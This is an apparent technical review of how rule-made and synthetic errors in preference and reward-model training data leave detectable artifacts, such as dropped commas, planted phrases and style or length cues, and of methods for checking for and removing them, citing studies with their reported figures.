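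Lin and colleagues then searched 1,161 real reviews by hand and found 20 false claims. Their detector, trained only on inserted errors, caught all 20. This is strong evidence that it hadn't just learned to spot sentences written by a language model, unless the reviewers had used one. With so few errors, though, the true recall is uncertain. A detector that catches 86% of errors would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

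The detector also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without a false claim. With roughly 250 false alarms, only about one warning in 14 was correct. Much of this was because few reviews contained a false claim, but Lin and colleagues also found a pattern that their inserted errors didn't cover. Reviewers sometimes quote an exaggerated claim from the paper to criticise it, and the detector attributed the claim to the reviewer.

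## Checks for reliance on corruption artifacts

Suppose a corruption rule reads the result in "5 × 250 = 1,250", adds 100 and writes "5 × 250 = 1350". The arithmetic is now wrong, as intended, but the rule has also dropped the comma, because programs print numbers without one by default. A simple classifier could then pick out the rejected responses by the missing comma. That doesn't prove that a model trained on the pairs uses commas to judge answers. If the model does use them, the effect may be harmless, or the model may learn less arithmetic than it could have or start adding commas where they don't belong, as in the year "2,026".

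Three questions each need their own evidence: whether an artifact is detectable, whether the trained model uses it, and whether using it makes the model worse.

### A detectable cue with no measured use

In the October 2026 audit, Xin tested the detection of artifacts separately from their use. The questions came from GooseReason, a set of 700,000 that pairs human-written correct options with synthetic wrong ones. Xin's classifier received only five statistics about each option, such as its share of rare words and its variation in sentence length. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct option above a random wrong one, was 0.562, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

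On code, the AUROC was 0.416. Xin inspected ten code questions and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one token changed, much like the output of a mutation operator. Such small differences explain a score near 0.5, but not one clearly below it. Perhaps options from the same question were in both the training and test data. A classifier trained on several wrong near-copies of a correct option will tend to label the correct one wrong too. Xin's simpler classifier, which can't easily memorise individual options, scored 0.503.

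To test whether models use the cue, Xin trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded choosing the right letter. One copy trained on the original questions and the other on versions whose options had all been reworded by a language model. Xin then tested both on 900 reworded questions, first as they were and then with one wrong option restored to its original wording. Restoring it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points for the model trained on the original questions and by 2.7 points for the other, so training on the original questions didn't seem to make the model rely more on the cue.

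Those two drops differ by five questions. If restoring the option changed a fifth of a model's answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the difference would be about 19 questions. The study would then have had an 80% chance of detecting extra reliance only if that reliance lowered the model's accuracy by around 6 percentage points.

The models also trained very little, seeing at most 480 questions over 60 steps with a batch size of eight. On mathematics, both scored between 10% and 17%, well below guessing, so they probably often failed to give a valid letter.

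The test may have a deeper problem. A language model wrote the restored option, and in the original data such text was always wrong. A model that had learned to recognise it should have avoided the restored option, not chosen it. The size of the drop in accuracy is therefore not clear evidence for or against reliance.

DPO pairs probably make a cue easier to learn than these multiple-choice questions do. Xin's models saw four options side by side and earned a reward only for the letter they answered with. DPO changes the probabilities of the answers themselves, so if rejected responses lack commas, the loss acts directly on the tokens where the commas should be.

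### Cues that one model uses and another ignores

Sentence-pair classifiers provide stronger evidence that models ignore some detectable cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The researchers had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs and ran these on 5,000 training examples. They kept ten that predicted a label in one part of the data and again in another. The second test helps exclude patterns that worked by luck, since anyone who tries hundreds of patterns will find some that do.

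They then had GPT-4o edit sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. One of the strongest patterns, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but neither model used it.

The cues harmed BERT, which scored 52.4% on a test in which shared words often suggest the wrong label. It scored 65.0% after training that discounted whatever the patterns alone could predict. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. The same dataset can therefore harm one model much more than another, so developers have to check the model they are training.

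Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs for testing reward models, for patterns that predict the label. Length, formatting and stock phrases predicted it in several parts of the benchmark. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns did, perhaps because the better answer there depends on the prompt. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any model used the patterns they found.

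### A planted phrase

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in a set of 700,000 preference pairs. They trained a reward model on the result, then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each new prompt, put the phrase in front of some at random, and had the model pick the best. It favoured answers with the phrase regardless of their quality, though the paper shows the size of the effect only in a graph.

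This artifact would hardly have raised a classifier's AUROC. A classifier that relied on the phrase alone would identify a tenth of the chosen responses with certainty and guess on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, slightly below the 0.562 in Xin's audit. An AUROC near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a dataset is clean, because a small group of pairs can have obvious labels without raising the average much.

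To reduce the effect, Liu and colleagues added pairs that reused answers from other prompts. Suppose one prompt asks why leaves change colour and two others ask about boiling eggs and changing a tyre. For the prompt about leaves, either of its own answers beats the answer about eggs, and the answers about eggs and tyres tie. An answer about eggs that begins with "Sure, here is the response:" loses or ties in these pairs, so the phrase no longer reliably predicts the winner. The reward model trained with these extra pairs picked answers with the phrase less often.

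The method also helped when no phrase had been planted. Liu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model and an augmented one to label pairs for DPO. The model trained on the ordinary reward model's labels had a length-adjusted win rate of 33.5% on AlpacaEval 2, while the one trained on the augmented reward model's labels reached 52.5% with shorter answers. This suggests that reliance on artifacts had hurt performance substantially, although the augmented reward model also trained on more than three times as many pairs.

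The method is less suited to rule-made errors. It treats anything that makes an answer better or worse regardless of the prompt as an artifact, and "36 − 8 = 26" is false whatever the prompt. If a correct solution and its corrupted copy both appear under an unrelated prompt, the method labels them a tie. The augmented reward model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, which may reflect this problem.

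### Biases from ordinary preference data

Reward models can learn the wrong thing even when nobody has planted a phrase in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness in four reward models that shared a training dataset. In the 2,500 pairs they examined from that dataset, when only one answer used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

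The researchers tested the models by comparing controlled pairs of rewrites. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one of the five features, then rewrote that version to remove it. Both versions in a pair came from GPT-4o, so its stylistic habits couldn't distinguish one from the other.

Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists about as much, so this preference did little harm. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. A lean of 54.4% in the data seems too slight to explain this by itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a reward model on data without the lean, so the link to the training data remains a correlation.

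To correct the biases, they took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these new pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not overvalued lists or flattery before, and the new pairs trained them to undervalue both.

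The reward models learned to penalize what the edits had added to the rejected responses, even where people didn't mind it. Anyone who edits rejected responses risks the same result.

### Rejecting an answer whatever the prompt

The most direct evidence about DPO comes from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*. They collected answers in which Qwen3-4B had broken some of a prompt's constraints, for example by writing three bullet points when the user asked for two. The model then corrected its answers using hints, and the researchers trained it with DPO on 1,443 pairs to prefer the corrections.

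For each of 146 held-out pairs, a stronger model wrote a new prompt that suited the failed answer better, such as one asking for three bullet points. In a blind check of 200 such prompts, the human majority agreed with the reversed preference for 99% of them. The table shows how often the trained model's implicit reward ranked the two answers correctly.

| Training pairs | Original prompt (%) | New prompt (%) |
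|---|---|---|
| Corrections preferred | 99.3 | 6.8 |
| The same, with 282 pairs duplicated | 99.3 | 6.8 |
| The same, plus 282 with constraints reversed mechanically | 95.9 | 32.9 |
| The same, plus 282 with prompts written to fit the failed answer | 100.0 | 62.3 |

After ordinary DPO, the model almost always preferred the correction, even when the failed answer was the right one. It had learned to reject a kind of answer mostly regardless of the prompt. Adding pairs with the labels reversed helped a lot, but the average margin under the new prompts only rose to about zero, which means the model became roughly neutral between the two answers.

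This reliance hurt the model's performance on multilingual conversations with several instructions. Its third-turn score fell from 69.5 before training to 66.1 after ordinary DPO, but rose to 70.5 when the training included reversed pairs. Ordinary DPO also increased the average answer length on another instruction benchmark from 1,584 to 5,920 tokens, so length may be one of the features the model learned to prefer.

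The model wrote the failed answers itself, so a corruption rule didn't cause any of this. But a rule that edits answers to violate instructions produces the same kind of data, because the edited answer is always the rejected one.

### Checking rule-made pairs

#### A classifier that can't see the prompt

The cheapest check needs only the preference pairs:

1. Remove the prompts and mark each answer as chosen or rejected.
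2. Divide the data by prompt, so that an answer and its corrupted copy never end up on opposite sides of the split.
3. Train a simple classifier on surface features such as length, punctuation, digits and opening words.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out answers, then look separately at those it is most certain about.

The last step would detect a phrase planted in a tenth of the answers. In the case of the missing commas, the classifier would identify the cause directly.

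The classifier should be too weak to do the task. A strong language model can detect without the prompt that "5 × 250 = 1350" is false, so its success wouldn't prove that there is an artifact. With instruction violations, however, even a strong classifier should do no better than guessing if the dataset uses each answer under two prompts with opposite labels.

#### A harmless edit of the same form

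To find out whether the model uses the artifact, a developer can make the edit without the error. For the missing comma, this means changing "1,250" to "1250" in a correct solution. Adding the wrong number with a comma, "1,350", completes the set. The developer then computes the implicit reward of all four versions. Here are invented results for two models, with the reward of the original answer set to zero:

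| Result in the solution | Correct? | Comma? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1,350 | No | Yes | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| 1250 | Yes | No | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| 1350 | No | No | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The training pairs compare only 1,250 with 1350, so both models have a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049. Model A has learned mostly about the error and model B mostly about the comma. The implicit reward measures change from the reference model, so it excludes any bias against "1250" that the model had before DPO.

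This is the most informative check for rule-made data, and it's easy to run because the rule already contains the code for the edit. It requires the developer to suspect a particular artifact, so the classifier should come first.

#### A rule the model hasn't seen

Testing on a held-out corruption rule can reveal artifacts that nobody suspects. The developer might train on pairs from two rules, one that adds 100 and one that changes a single digit, then test on pairs from a third rule that swaps two digits. If the model correctly ranks 98% of new pairs from the training rules but only 60% of pairs from the third, it has probably learned something specific to the training rules.

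However, the third rule may produce harder errors. Training a second model on pairs from that rule shows how well a model can do on them. If the second model also gets 60%, the drop is weak evidence of reliance on artifacts.

#### Natural errors

Finally, the developer should run a transfer test on the model's own mistakes and check whether the model makes fewer of them when it writes new answers.

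To find out whether an artifact does harm, a developer has to measure how it changes the model's new answers. The developer can do this by removing the artifact, training a second model on otherwise identical pairs, and comparing the two models' answers. Xin's design included such a control, and a developer with a larger budget could repeat it with longer training and a larger test.

### Removing artifacts

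The best way to remove a known artifact is to correct the rule that produces it. For example, if a rule writes "1350" without a comma, the developer can change it to write "1,350". If correcting the rule is difficult, the developer can pass both the correct and the corrupted answer through the same processing, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with their rewrites.

#### Several rules for each error

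Using several rules for the same type of error makes any one artifact less useful for spotting rejected responses. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the errors in training data for a search model, which learns to score relevant documents above irrelevant ones. They had a language model work out what a query required, then write documents that failed one requirement by naming the wrong thing, drifting to a related question, or breaking a condition such as a date. They also gave the language model real documents as examples of style. The share of generated documents that fell into clusters containing no real documents was 24% with ordinary prompting and 3% with the new method. They didn't measure the effect of variety separately from that of the style examples.

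#### Matching length

In the human preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, but rules that delete or add text can easily create a larger gap. Park, Jwa and colleagues found in *OffsetBias* (2024) that length began to mislead their judge model when the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. That figure comes from one model, and DPO may well pick up smaller differences, so it's safer to match the two answers' lengths closely, as Hossain and Karmaker did in their extraction data.

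#### Filtering leaked cues

When a language model writes the errors, its wording may reveal that they are errors. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra (2026), in *LiteSearch-VL*, had GPT-5 write plausible wrong steps for small models that search the web to answer questions about images. A program discarded any step that hinted it was wrong with phrases like "I might mistakenly", contained the correct final answer, or referred to a nonexistent image. They also told GPT-5 to stay in character and to mention only existing images. In a fixed sample, the share of steps with a problem fell from 54% to zero.

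DPO on the filtered pairs raised average accuracy by 1.0 point for one model and 1.7 for another, and chance could explain both gains. No run used unfiltered pairs, so the effect of filtering on the trained model is unknown. Rule-based corruption doesn't produce phrases like these, but a similar program could look for unusual number formats, broken punctuation or gaps in step numbers.

#### Balancing the cue

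A developer can also add pairs in which the artifact appears in the opposite response. To stop judge models from favouring the polished style of strong models, Park and colleagues created 8,504 pairs in which GPT-4 or another strong model wrote a rejected response containing a serious error, and the chosen responses came from a variety of sources. Adding these to 268,000 ordinary pairs raised a judge model's accuracy on a test with misleading answers from 63.7% to 76.3%.

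The same pairs had mixed effects on a reward model. It was not misled by length in 14 of 17 cases, up from 7, but when the wrong answer repeated familiar knowledge, it got only 7 of 12 cases right, down from 11. Park and colleagues warn that such data can introduce the opposite bias. For the commas, avoiding this means removing them from only enough chosen responses to make both formats equally common on each side.

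#### Regularising against the source

Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss. Each query in their data came with 15 irrelevant documents from a real collection and 3 that a language model had written. The search model could learn to recognise the written ones by style, which would show up as a characteristic range of scores. They converted the scores of all 18 documents into probabilities and added a term to the loss:

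$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{extra}}=-H+\left(P-\tfrac{3}{18}\right)^2$$

Here $P$ is the total probability of the three written documents, and $H$ is the entropy of how that probability is divided among them, which is highest when the shares are equal. The term therefore discourages the model from scoring the written documents, as a group, very differently from the real ones.

The table gives the quality of the search rankings on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

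| Irrelevant documents in training | Without the extra term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 56.75 | |
| Real, plus ordinary generated ones | 53.16 | 57.11 |
| Real, plus improved generated ones | 57.61 | 59.02 |

The model performed worse with ordinary generated documents than with none. The extra term more than offset this loss, adding 3.95 points. It added only 1.41 points with the improved documents, which had fewer artifacts to exploit.

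This is difficult to use in DPO. In the search data, both the real and the generated documents were wrong answers, so scoring them alike did no harm. If every rejected response in a preference dataset is an edited answer and every chosen one is unedited, a term that gives edited and unedited answers similar rewards directly opposes the preference loss. A developer would first need rejected responses from a second source, such as the model's own errors, or chosen responses with harmless edits.
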